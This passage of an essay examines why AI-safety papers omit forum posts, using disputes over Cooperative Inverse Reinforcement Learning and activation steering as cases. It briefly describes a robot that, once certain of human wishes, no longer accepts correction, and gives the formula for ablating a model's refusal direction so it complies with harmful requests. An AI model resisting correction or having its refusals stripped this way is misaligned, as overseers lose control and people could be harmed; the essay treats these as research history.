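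Authors who object to these communities on principle should be expected to criticize them openly and cite them, because a critic can't refute a view without saying who holds it. Gebru and Torres cite the writers they attack. In the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how AI safety produces its knowledge. They describe an "epistemic community" that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and whose moral convictions merge with its claims to knowledge. Because they treat the forums as evidence about a culture, they have to refer to them. A paper that compares research on scheming AI with the failed ape-language studies of the 1970s warns of "groupthink" in a tight-knit community and discusses that community's studies by name.

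An author who objects to the communities on principle could also boycott them by refusing to cite them. Sara Ahmed adopted a policy of citing no white men in *Living a Feminist Life* (2017), but she announced it. An unannounced boycott persuades nobody, and an author who has used a forum post's idea should still credit the post.

Of the three motives, only reputation and aversion easily explain why a paper would leave a relevant post out of its references without comment. The best testimony about both comes from one researcher.

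### The argument over Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on AI alignment at MIT, spent five days criticising LessWrong on Twitter, mostly arguing with Oliver Habryka. One participant said that GPT-4 had come out about two years earlier, which dates the exchange to around 2025.

Hadfield-Menell said that the community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He described an economist who had published a paper on alignment, arguing that a certain result followed from certain assumptions, and then posted about it on LessWrong. Commenters, he said, only told the economist that the assumptions were false, and the economist gave up on the subject. Habryka asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell declined because it would identify the person, and Habryka suspected that the story left something out. Hadfield-Menell then turned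 to his own work, which others could check.

As a doctoral student at CHAI, he had written a 2016 paper with Stuart Russell and others on Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (CIRL), a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows this at the start. The robot has to learn it by watching and interacting with the human.

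A companion paper on an "off-switch game" shows why this uncertainty might make a robot safer. Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$, which the robot doesn't know. If it acts at once, it expects $E[U]$. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it instead waits and lets a rational human decide whether to switch it off, the human will allow the action only when $U$ is positive, so the robot expects $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since

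$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0),$$

waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. But the advantage disappears once the robot is certain about $U$. Writers on LessWrong call this the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that has learned all it can about human wishes no longer has a reason to accept correction, and it may have learned them wrongly.

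Hadfield-Menell said he had intended CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems precisely and comparing proposals, and had never presented it as a solution. Yet for ten years, he said, people from LessWrong sought him out at his lab and at conferences to explain that CIRL didn't solve alignment. Many changed their minds when he talked to them in person, but he found it hard to get them out of an adversarial mindset, whereas students and academic colleagues understood the idea easily. He said this experience was part of why he had kept his distance. It still affected "how much I cite LW" and what he told his students about the site, if he recommended it at all. He didn't want to put them through the same thing.

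Habryka answered that forum users had discussed CIRL in over a hundred posts and at least five hundred comments. He had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject. If anything, he thought the idea had received too much attention, since several capable people had worked on it full-time for years. He also pointed out that Russell, the more prominent author, had promoted CIRL as a new framework for developing AI and made far stronger claims for it than those in the paper. Critics were responding to Russell's claims, and Hadfield-Menell had never posted or commented on LessWrong, so its users had no easy way to learn that he saw the paper differently.

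Hadfield-Menell agreed that he hadn't posted there. He had watched how the site received people who didn't share its beliefs, and a reply from a leading figure that began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" confirmed his impression. He didn't accept that the critics had only been answering Russell, and cited a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey. In his reading, it implied that one of his own earlier papers had ignored the possibility of a robot with a mistaken model of human wishes. According to its abstract, the earlier paper analyses exactly this possibility.

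Lawrence Chan, another former CHAI student, took a position between the two. He agreed with Habryka that Russell had framed the idea differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't put his own version on the forum. But he thought forum users had engaged with CIRL uncharitably, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. He recalled that Hadfield-Menell had explained his view to several frequent users of the site, including him, and was sorry that he had never written it up. Chan estimated that about 25 hours of work, using CIRL to analyse the proposals forum users cared about, would have improved the discussion.

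Other researchers described similar experiences. Michael Cohen had designed an agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as maximally bad. He posted his work on the forum and found readers uninterested in whether its practical obstacles could be overcome, though he said nobody had been rude to him. His case weakens Habryka's view that Hadfield-Menell would have had a good discussion if he had posted. Habryka thought readers were more likely to have been silent because the paper was dense than because of its conclusion.

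Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, thought the two sides were arguing about different people. He divided the community into three groups. The largest is the site's active users, who hold diverse beliefs, produce excellent research and often criticise the site themselves. A smaller core, close to MIRI, shares tastes and beliefs, and Kulveit placed Habryka in it. The rest, whom he called "the LW mob", defer to that core and identify with the site. He thought Hadfield-Menell's criticisms were mostly wrong about the active users and most accurate about the mob. He found the core harder to judge because its members reason well individually but less well together. Hadfield-Menell said this made sense to him and that he had found the active users pretty good.

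The two main participants never settled the matter. On the fourth day Habryka wrote a long summary, saying that another researcher had just shown him a point he had missed in the off-switch paper. He granted that Hadfield-Menell's framing had received little engagement. Hadfield-Menell said he hadn't read the summary and wouldn't, because it opened by disputing how widely academics follow the norms he had described. Habryka called him a dick, and they went on arguing about who had misrepresented whom. Hadfield-Menell later said he had wanted to have one such argument in public so that others could see what they were like, and that he had also had many good discussions with people from LessWrong.

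### What one author's testimony can establish

Hadfield-Menell's statement is direct evidence that a respected alignment researcher who knows the forums well cites them less because of how people there treated him. Even if he misjudged the site's users, his aversion would still affect his references.

It doesn't explain any particular omission. He named no post that he had left out of a paper, and an author can cite a site less while still citing every post that matters. When someone stops recommending LessWrong to students, the students will also know less about it, and their missing citations will come from ignorance. Hadfield-Menell said he was confident he had understood the forum literature well between 2014 and 2016, but had stopped watching it closely after that. He didn't say why. If his work omitted a later post, an outsider couldn't tell whether he disliked the source or hadn't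 seen the post.

He also made the remark during a heated quarrel, when people tend to state their grievances strongly. We can't tell from one case how common the attitude is. The people who joined the thread to agree with him were self-selected, and none of them mentioned citations.

Hadfield-Menell said that machine learning researchers in general had engaged only shallowly with his work because the paper cited Nick Bostrom and took Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro seriously. Bostrom is the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the forums' concerns to a wide audience, and Omohundro is a computer scientist who had argued that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself and gather resources. A university press published *Superintelligence*, so the medium can't have been the problem. If Hadfield-Menell is right, researchers were reacting to the people and their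 ideas, and citing a forum post by one of them would presumably have hurt the paper's reception more.

Hadfield-Menell was inferring why other people reacted as they did, and Chan gave a competing explanation. Chan recalled that reviewers often mistook papers that offered a framework for papers that offered an algorithm, and then complained that there was no algorithm. That would produce shallow engagement no matter whom a paper cited. But another forum commenter shared Hadfield-Menell's impression of Bostrom, describing him as one of the few people in this circle whom academics hear and saying that many of them view him with scepticism as a result.

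The episode also counts against assuming that authors won't cite a source if they would be penalized for it. Hadfield-Menell cited Bostrom and, in his view, was penalized. Another author who expected the same penalty might leave the reference out, and the strongest evidence for the reputational motive would be an author's admission of doing so for the sake of appearances. Evidence that colleagues look down on a source shows only that authors would have a reason to leave it out.

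Some forum users are cold toward academia too. A commenter under *Publish or perish*, the 2023 LessWrong post in which Krueger urged alignment researchers to submit papers, said that Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia" had become a wider norm through his influence and had set the field back. An outsider who had posted there for almost a year complained of users who think they are the smartest people in the room and ignore existing work. Habryka recalled dozens of frustrating conversations with academics who dismissed arguments about AI more capable than humans because they thought such systems impossible or very distant. He described trying to publish on existential risk in academic venues before 2022 as hell. Someone who has met contempt from one side may decide that its literature isn't worth the trouble.

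### What readers disliked in 2022

Dislike of the communities is hard to separate from dislike of how they write. A small 2022 pilot study, run by people sympathetic to effective altruism, gives some indication of which mattered more at the time. The organisers asked randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences to read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. About 28 people rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

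Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* came first for liking, informativeness and agreement. Steinhardt is a machine learning professor at Berkeley, and his essays argue that larger models can develop abilities that smaller ones show little sign of. Texts by the machine learning researchers Sam Bowman, John Schulman and Stuart Russell also did fairly well. A talk about power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on existential risk, came last for liking and informativeness. That talk and an essay by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, tied for last on agreement. The organisers thought both were excellent and noted that effective altruists liked them. In written comments, the readers asked for work by AI researchers and for evidence instead of speculation. Some disliked philosophical arguments and the emphasis on existential risk or on fear.

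Readers in this sample responded to who was writing and to how technical and how alarming the text was. Publication on a forum doesn't seem to have put them off, since Steinhardt's essays also appeared on LessWrong and Schulman had posted his there. If authors choose citations the same way, a forum post by a machine learning professor would be much more likely to be cited than a philosophical one by a pseudonymous user, even if no author had a policy on citing LessWrong.

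This evidence is weak. The organisers couldn't separate the effects of author, style and argument, since each text combined all three. The same people read all eight texts in a set order, so an early one may have affected their view of the rest. One commenter pointed out that the better-liked texts were less insistent about catastrophe. If so, the ratings may partly reflect how comfortable the texts were to read. The study also measured whether readers liked the texts, and people cite plenty of work they don't enjoy. Finally, it describes researchers' attitudes before ChatGPT changed the public discussion of AI.

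### Whether the stigma has faded

Alignment became respectable quickly. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited people in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Saphra told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Krueger described the old dismissal as something from the recent past. Hadfield-Menell said he had just run a peer-reviewed conference track on alignment. Some reviewers who would have disapproved of the subject in 2016 may now be working on it.

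The forums' standing may not have improved as much. Effective altruism's reputation suffered badly in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. When Gebru and Torres published their article, after the 2023 statement, concern about AI risk had already spread through the companies, and that was part of what worried them. An author today can think alignment matters and still not want to appear to belong to the community that first took it up.

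The forums may also have improved. Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who had spent years correcting forum users' misreadings of CIRL, thought LessWrong had become less unwelcoming since GPT-4 came out, partly because users can now rate their agreement with a comment separately from its quality. People who left the site over an argument in 2016 aren't there to notice the change, so their aversion fades more slowly.

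Some academics have a financial reason to associate with these communities. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that everyone wants to work on mechanistic interpretability because students need advisors, funders need grant recipients and there is free pizza. An author who hopes for a grant from donors close to effective altruism has little reason to hide a LessWrong reference, but may still worry about how an anonymous conference reviewer will react to it.

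As AI safety has become respectable, authors also have less need to cite the forums. Someone writing in 2016 about whether an AI would resist being switched off could hardly avoid citing Bostrom, Omohundro or MIRI, because few others had written about it. Today the same author can cite refereed papers and reports from AI companies. The forum post that first raised a point may then go uncited because better-known sources are available, even if the author would not be embarrassed to cite it.

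## The incentive to present an idea as new

An author who has nothing against the forums may still prefer not to mention a post that makes the paper look less original. This motive explains a missing citation only if the author knew of the post, saw that it anticipated the paper, expected citing it to hurt the paper's chances, and omitted the citation for that reason.

### How reviewers score originality

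Conference reviewers grade originality directly. On the 2026 NeurIPS review form, they rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), then give an overall score from 1 to 6. The form's example of a paper that deserves the lowest overall score is one with "well-known results". Under the 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, new insight into existing methods counts as original, and so does a well-reasoned combination of old techniques. Reviewers are also asked whether the paper makes clear how it differs from earlier work and cites that work, so a careful account of predecessors should help an author's score.

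Papers whose main contribution is a bold idea with preliminary evidence face a stricter novelty requirement. They must contain "highly novel ideas", so an old post stating the idea weakens their case for acceptance more than it would for a paper with many experiments. NeurIPS also tells reviewers who doubt a paper's novelty to support the objection with references. An author who cites a close antecedent therefore gives reviewers a reference they can use.

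Papers that reviewers mark down for novelty are more likely to be rejected. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, then predicted each reviewer's initial rating from the labels. A weakness in novelty or contribution had the largest weight (0.47), ahead of weak experiments (0.32), and overlap with prior work was among the most common novelty complaints. But the labels predicted ratings only modestly better than review length alone, and Kargaran and colleagues stress that their results are correlational.

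*AppliedScientist* (2026) used a language model to sort the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers. Execution problems accounted for 48% of the rejections, problems with the idea itself, such as too little novelty or significance, for 35%, and both together for 17%. When an automated system revised papers in response to an AI reviewer, new experiments and clearer writing often resolved objections about execution but rarely changed the reviewer's judgment of novelty. If human reviewers also rarely change their judgment of novelty, an author has more reason to prevent a novelty objection than to plan on answering it.

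It is less clear that one extra citation would provoke the objection. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, used reviews from 2022 and 2023, when ICLR asked reviewers to rate technical and empirical novelty separately. For each scale, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. The conference rejected nearly every paper that all its reviewers rated low, but novelty ratings were hard to separate from general quality. An automated judge meant to compare each paper with earlier work matched the reviewers' ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.69 for technical novelty). It did just as well when given summaries of the wrong earlier work, so it was apparently judging the title and abstract. If reviewers judge novelty in a similar way, an accurate reference to an obscure post would hardly change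 their ratings.

### When leaving out a source pays

A simple model compares what an author gains by omitting a source with what they risk. Let $\Delta p$ be the increase in the chance of acceptance, $V$ the value of acceptance to the author, $q$ the chance that somebody notices the omission, and $L$ the loss if somebody does. Omission pays when

$$\Delta p \cdot V > q \cdot L$$

The numbers below are invented for illustration, on a scale where acceptance is worth 100.

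| | Forum post | Well-known paper |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of acceptance, $\Delta p$ | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Expected gain, $\Delta p \cdot V$ | 2 | 15 |
| Chance that somebody notices, $q$ | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Loss if somebody notices, $L$ | 20 | 60 |
| Expected loss, $q \cdot L$ | 0.6 | 54 |
| Does omission pay? | Yes, by 1.4 | No, by 39 |

An author would gain more by hiding the well-known paper, but the reviewers have read it. Hiding the forum post gains little, but the risk is even smaller. The same holds for an obscure thesis or a workshop paper from another field, so the model predicts omission of little-known sources in general. The gain is also small enough that a mild dislike of acting dishonestly, anything above 1.4 on this scale, would lead an author to cite the post.

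Reviewers do check claims of novelty. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined reviews of 182 ICLR papers and found that reviewers independently verified how a paper related to earlier work, looked for gaps in its related-work section and separated its framing from the technical facts. It sampled only papers whose reviews discussed novelty at length, so it probably overstates how hard the average reviewer looks. According to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), conferences' reviewer guidelines hardly ever specify how thoroughly to check citations. Among those it examined, only ICLR's explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up related work.

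Software may make uncited antecedents more likely to be detected. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that searches for relevant papers missing from a submission and uses them to challenge claims of novelty. This account of its strengths comes from a language model's summary of comparisons with a rival system, which is weak evidence. The reviewer would catch an uncited forum post only if it searched beyond the academic literature.

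If NeurIPS finds plagiarism, it can reject every paper the author has under consideration and inform the author's institution, but an unacknowledged resemblance to a blog post would rarely lead to such a finding. Usually the worst that happens is that a reviewer asks for the reference and the authors add it. The omission may hurt the authors more if the uncited person is the reviewer. Barnett analysed peer reviews for signs of this in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* One of the article's referees summarised the results as showing that some reviewers request citations to their own work and may base their decisions on whether the authors comply. A pseudonymous forum writer who has never reviewed for a conference can't do this, although many alignment researchers now do review.

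### The conflict with the reviewed-work rule

If reviewers believe that only refereed work counts, citing a forum post doesn't make a paper seem less novel to them. Then $\Delta p$ and the left side of the inequality are zero, and an author gains nothing by omitting the citation, however unlikely detection is. An author who hides a post to protect a claim of novelty must expect some reviewer to count that post as prior art. The two explanations therefore partly undercut each other, because the more firmly a field ignores unreviewed work, the less its authors gain by concealing it.

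Both can still hold if authors are unsure what reviewers think. Let $w$ be the chance that reviewers who see the post count it against the paper, and suppose that doing so would lower the chance of acceptance by 0.10. The table's figure of 0.02 then corresponds to $w = 0.2$. Suppose also that an author whose omission comes to light loses 10 in any case, and another 50 if reviewers count the post. With a 3% chance of detection and $V = 100$, omission pays when

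$$10w > 0.03\,(10 + 50w)$$

which holds for any $w$ above about 0.035. An author who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of meeting such a reviewer already has a reason to leave the post out, on these invented numbers. Conference instructions disagree about prior art, and reviewers disagree with one another, so that much doubt is realistic.

Besides reviewers, journalists, hiring committees and later authors also decide whose idea something was, and they may not care whether it first appeared in a forum post or a paper. A group that expects reviewers to ignore a post could still want a magazine profile not to mention it.

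The rule that forum posts don't count can also serve as an excuse. Someone who would be ashamed to hide a refereed paper may feel comfortable leaving out a post, because the rule eases guilt that would otherwise outweigh the small gain from the omission. The author might sincerely give the rule as the reason without noticing that the omission was also convenient. An outside reader can't tell the two motives apart in such a case, and the author may not be able to either.

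### Patents and other measurements

Patent applications seem a good place to look for strategic omission, because American law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know of, and each document they disclose may narrow what they can claim. Lampe (2012), in *Strategic Citation*, estimated that applicants withhold between 21% and 33% of relevant citations. If a firm had cited a document in an earlier patent, it presumably knew of it, so Lampe counted the document as withheld when a patent examiner had to add it to a later application. The rate varied with the size of the firm's patent portfolio and with indicators of the patent's value, and firms were significantly less likely to withhold citations for chemicals and drugs.

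Kuhn, Younge and Marco (2023), in *Strategic Citation: A Reassessment*, reject this result. They argue that Lampe's design conflicts with legal standards, including how courts identify strategic withholding, and with how applicants normally work. Using more comprehensive data, they find no evidence that applicants withhold citations. A large firm may have cited a document years ago through a different inventor and lawyer, so today's applicant may not know about it. Similarly, the current members of a research group may not know about a LessWrong post that a former member read. The patent evidence therefore doesn't establish that strategic omission is common even where the stakes are high.

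Patents resemble papers in some respects. As ACC Docket's *Duty of Disclosure for Patent Applicants* explains, applicants must reveal what they know but need not search for more, which is close to the distinction between ignorance and concealment in scholarly citation. In other respects the two differ:

- A patent examiner searches for prior art as part of the job, whereas a conference reviewer is a volunteer with several papers to read.
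- Withholding can cost a patent holder everything. Petherbridge, Rantanen and Wagner, in *Unenforceability*, study the doctrine under which a court can refuse to enforce a patent because the applicant misbehaved. Authors face nothing as predictable.
- Patent law has no reviewed-work rule, and a public web page can count as prior art.
- A citation only limits a patent, but it can also help a paper by showing that the authors know the field or by supplying a method for them to beat.

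Since the direction of these differences varies, a withholding rate from patents, even an undisputed one, would not transfer to papers.

Authors have a lot of discretion over what they cite. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* surveyed authors and found that 54% of citations had little or no influence on the people citing them. Authors could drop many of these references without hiding a significant influence. The study also found that readers who see a low citation count think less of a paper and read it more superficially. A forum post usually has few citations or none, so it adds little to an argument's authority, and an author short of space might cut it first without trying to make the work look new. However, the survey asked authors only about works they had cited, not about what they had left out or why.

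### Activation steering, where both sides asked for credit

A series of disputes over steering language models shows how easily an argument about credit can look like evidence of concealment. In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues published an Alignment Forum post on changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. They ran GPT-2 on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each. They then added the difference, multiplied by a strength $c$, to the activations produced by a new text:

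$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}})$$

When given an opening about hating someone, the altered model continued it affectionately. A preprint followed that summer. In October, Andy Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, a longer paper that extracts a direction from many pairs of contrasting prompts and uses it to detect a concept such as honesty and to control the model.

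Zou and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' earlier preprint and use its method as a baseline, which their own methods beat on a test of truthfulness. The antecedent helped their paper by giving them a method to outperform. An earlier statement of a thesis can't be used as a baseline, so authors have more to lose by citing it.

The first complaint came from Dan Hendrycks, later the senior author of *Representation Engineering*, who commented that Turner and colleagues' post hadn't dealt properly with related work. He had in mind a paper on task vectors, which steer a model by adding differences between the weights of two trained versions of it. Turner's side answered that weights and activations are different, and that the post already discussed the paper in a footnote, which ambiguous formatting had made easy to miss. They also expanded their appendix on related work. One reader sided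 with Hendrycks and said that without a clearer comparison it was hard to tell whether the post was new. Another thought that posting on LessWrong was more like submitting to a journal than publishing in one, so a comment pointing out a missing reference meant the system was working as intended.

The preprint also credited earlier refereed work. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had learned steering vectors by optimisation in 2022, and Turner and colleagues presented their contribution as computing the vectors directly from pairs of prompts.

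The citation that did go missing was the forum's. In April 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues posted evidence that a single direction $v$ in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing that direction made models comply:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $v$ has length 1. The post didn't cite *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks and Zou replied that the earlier paper had already shown that adding a direction could make a model comply. Removing the direction, in their view, was only a special case of adding it, with the strength set to $-(v \cdot h)$. The algebra supports them. Arditi's answer was that the special case matters, since the strength now varies with each input, and that removal worked much better in practice.

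In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi called the request for a citation "highly reasonable", accepted fault for the missing reference and said that the group had since written a related-work section citing Zou and colleagues. Arditi said the first reply had dealt only with the charge of duplicating earlier work because the critics had added the sentence asking for a citation later, without noting the edit. Another reader regretted that both sides seemed to assume bad faith, and thought the critics had improved the post.

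Neither side's statements show that anyone left out a source to look original. Arditi and colleagues had no acceptance decision to influence when they posted, though they could still gain credit from readers. If writers omit a close antecedent even when they have so little to gain, an omission from a conference paper isn't by itself a sign that someone was trying to look original.

Citing a source doesn't settle how much credit it deserves, either. *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering* argues that Zou and colleagues did not show that their method adds much to linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations), which were already very well known, but it calls the paper's framing and empirical method useful. An author who wants to look original is safer citing a source briefly beside a dozen others than omitting it. No one can complain that the source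 is missing, and few readers will learn that it had already stated the main idea.

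## Evidence that tells the explanations apart

The five explanations lead to different predictions about which authors leave forum posts uncited, whether forum writers also leave papers uncited, and what authors do when someone shows them the earlier post.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Do authors who post on the forums omit forum antecedents? | Do forum posts omit published papers? | What do authors do when told of an antecedent? | Does one paper cite some posts and omit others? |
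|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors do not know the post | Rarely, and mostly old or obscure posts | Often, since forum writers have gaps in their reading too | Add it | Yes, citing the few they know |
| Searches do not find the post | Rarely, since they know the forums' terms | Often, where the two literatures use different terms | Add it | Yes, citing posts with names they could search for |
| Only reviewed work needs citing | Sometimes | No, because the rule favours papers | Decline, or add it as a courtesy | No, the rule excludes every post |
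| Distance from the communities | Rarely | No, unless forum writers keep their distance from academia | Decline, or cite a more respectable source | Only if they make exceptions for certain people |
| Gain from presenting the idea as new | Often, because they know which post came first | Sometimes, to get credit from readers | Dispute the resemblance, or mention the post briefly | Yes, and the closest post is missing |

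The prediction in the bottom right corner is the sharpest. An author protecting a claim of novelty can cite several posts on the same subject without weakening that claim, but not the one that states the paper's main idea. Checking this would require someone who knows both literatures to go through reference lists post by post. Nobody appears to have done it, so the evidence below concerns the other three observations.

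The most telling evidence is how forum writers treat published papers. Nobody referees their posts or scores them for originality, and people who shun the forums don't write for them. If forum writers still overlook relevant papers, the reason can't be conference rules, conference incentives or disdain for forums.

### Published papers that forum posts leave out

In the Platonic representation case, Huh and colleagues did not cite Wentworth, a forum writer who had himself left out related work in machine learning. By April 2021, when Wentworth posted on natural abstractions, machine learning researchers had long been asking whether different networks learn the same features, an idea some of them call the universality hypothesis. Li and colleagues had published their paper on the question in 2015. According to a researcher who later described the forums' citation habits, Wentworth's work referred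 to physics and statistics but not to similar research in machine learning. *Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review of the programme, also criticises its lack of engagement with existing work and calls universality an especially notable example.

The review also considers a possible defence, that some researchers should produce ideas while others formalise them, test them and connect them to the literature. It replies that the others may never do this work. Two of Wentworth's theorems had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers wrote out the first full proofs. Linking a post to earlier work is less glamorous than proving its theorems, so it seems at least as likely to go undone.

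In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe a larger gap of this kind. Language researchers were analysing the insides of neural networks by 2016 and had their own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, by 2018. Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in work on image models, and Chris Olah named it in 2020. Its practitioners turned to language models in 2021 without engaging with the people already studying them. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, on the forums, on chat servers or at invite-only workshops. Some argued against publishing at all because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities.

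Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited the technique to a paper from that year, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda evidently had no objection to crediting academics, since the guide cited published work, but he credited a recent paper instead of the first ones, as authors in every field do. Popular tutorials then repeated such gaps, because many of them begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

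The older community complained on social media once mechanistic researchers began publishing at conferences. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher at MIT, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives much the same history, adding that the newcomers argued their detailed explanations offered deeper insight and that the clash led to a productive exchange between the two groups.

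There was ignorance on both sides. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have taken the language researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest, when many language researchers didn't know that the other community existed. Contempt for LessWrong therefore doesn't explain those researchers' silence. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the older community and quote only a selection of complaints, so their history can't show how often forum posts left out published work.

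Alignment researchers have overlooked other fields as well. "AI safety via debate" proposed having two AI systems argue while a human judges which gave the better information. According to a survey of four alignment topics posted on LessWrong, the preprint did not mention some two decades of research on formal argument between software agents. Other researchers later used that field's tools to formalise debate. The survey gives several possible reasons for such gaps, including ignorance and deliberate omission, and praises a preprint on cooperative AI as an exception. Most of its examples are preprints from the alignment community, not forum posts, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when nobody reviews the work.

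One reader thought the surveyor expected too much, and compared the survey to faulting a paper on human psychology for not citing research on mice. The surveyor replied that authors needn't cite everything relevant, but should search briefly using similar keywords and say in a sentence if a neighbouring approach doesn't apply. The objection is reasonable for some of the survey's examples but weaker for debate, where both literatures are about agents that exchange arguments under rules.

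An older case concerns Daniel Dewey's paper on value learners, agents that learn what to value instead of starting with a fixed goal. A LessWrong commenter reported that a doctoral thesis from about 2003 already contained the fundamental idea, and that people learned this only when someone linked the thesis in the forum discussion. Asked why nobody had known, he blamed the community, himself included, for not checking the academic literature before starting work. This was the commenter's explanation, and Dewey might have given a different one.

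The researcher who described Wentworth's references also offers evidence about motives. In 2022 he urged forum writers to include related-work sections, and he remembers two objections. Some people felt that such a section forced them to share credit with academics. Others thought the academic literature held nothing of value, either because their own topics were so unusual or because academics were so unreasonable. The first objection reflects a wish for credit even where there are no reviewers to impress. In the second, forum writers are the ones keeping their distance. His account is second-hand, and he doesn't say how many people held either view.

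By 2026 he no longer believed in the remedy. As a conference reviewer he had seen many related-work sections that misrepresented the papers they cited, or suggested that the authors had read only the abstracts. He had also come to think that knowing a literature is much harder than he had assumed, and that junior researchers often don't know how to read papers quickly or check that they have understood them. Another researcher, who wrote a long critique of interpretability work on the Alignment Forum, had often heard people there advise beginners to start projects instead of reading widely. On both accounts, much of the work that forum writers don't cite is work they haven't read.

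Many forum posts, such as Nanda and Lieberum's on grokking, have no related-work section, so they leave out all prior work and don't single out academics. A conference paper, however, nearly always has a reference list, so a forum post it doesn't cite is missing from a list that somebody compiled. A high rate of omission on the forums would therefore not prove that conference authors omit posts for the same reasons that forum authors omit papers.

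Still, the evidence favours explanations that work the same way in both directions. Ignorance and differences in vocabulary can explain most of these cases without further assumptions. The reviewed-work rule can't explain any of them, and the wish for credit doesn't depend on novelty scores.

### Omissions by people who post on the forums

Forum users also seem to miss one another's posts. The researcher who had wanted related-work sections argued in a 2022 draft that the lack of citations on the forums led several people to derive the same results separately, though he gave no count. People who rederive a result usually haven't seen the earlier version.

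The best-documented omission by forum members is in the post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which did not cite Zou and colleagues' preprint. The group had carefully read the most relevant part of the preprint before writing the post and, by Arditi's account, had drawn inspiration from it. Zou and Hendrycks added that the post's lead author and its supervisor had each discussed the preprint with one of them months earlier.

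These facts rule out ignorance and a failed search. The reviewed-work rule is an unlikely reason, because the post was unreviewed and its writers drew on preprints. Distance is also an unlikely reason, since both groups work on AI safety and talk to each other. Arditi said he had overlooked the need for a related-work section in a blog post, and the group already planned to include one in the paper, citing Zou and colleagues. The critics thought the omission made the post look like a bigger advance than it was. It may have done so without anyone intending it.

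If Arditi's account is right, the writers knew the source, should have cited it and forgot to, so none of the five explanations applies. Any estimate of why well-informed authors leave out a source has to allow for such oversights.

In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, welcomed the preprint at the centre of the dispute as important work but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote his remark among the complaints about the mechanistic community. So the people who asked for a citation in 2024 had apparently not cited their own predecessors.

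### Updating on an author who reads the forums

Suppose a paper omits a forum antecedent, and a reader then learns that its author reads the forums regularly. Bayes' rule shows how far this should change the reader's view of the cause. Let $R$ be the fact that the author reads the forums and $H_i$ one of the possible causes:

$$P(H_i \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(R \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

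All the starting values below are invented. The second column shows how probable each cause seemed before the reader knew anything about the author. The third shows how often authors who omit a post for that reason are regular forum readers.

| Cause | Before, $P(H_i)$ | $P(R \mid H_i)$ | Product | After, $P(H_i \mid R)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the post | 45% | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 16% |
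| Search failed | 20% | 0.05 | 0.0100 | 7% |
| Reviewed-work rule | 10% | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 15% |
| Distance | 5% | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 4% |
| Wish to look original | 10% | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 29% |
| Oversight | 10% | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 29% |

The products add up to 0.1375, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The combined probability of ignorance and failed searches falls from 65% to under a quarter. The probabilities of oversight and the wish to look original both almost triple, because these explanations require that the author knew the post. The reviewed-work rule becomes slightly more likely. Distance becomes slightly less likely, since people who dislike the forums mostly don't read them.

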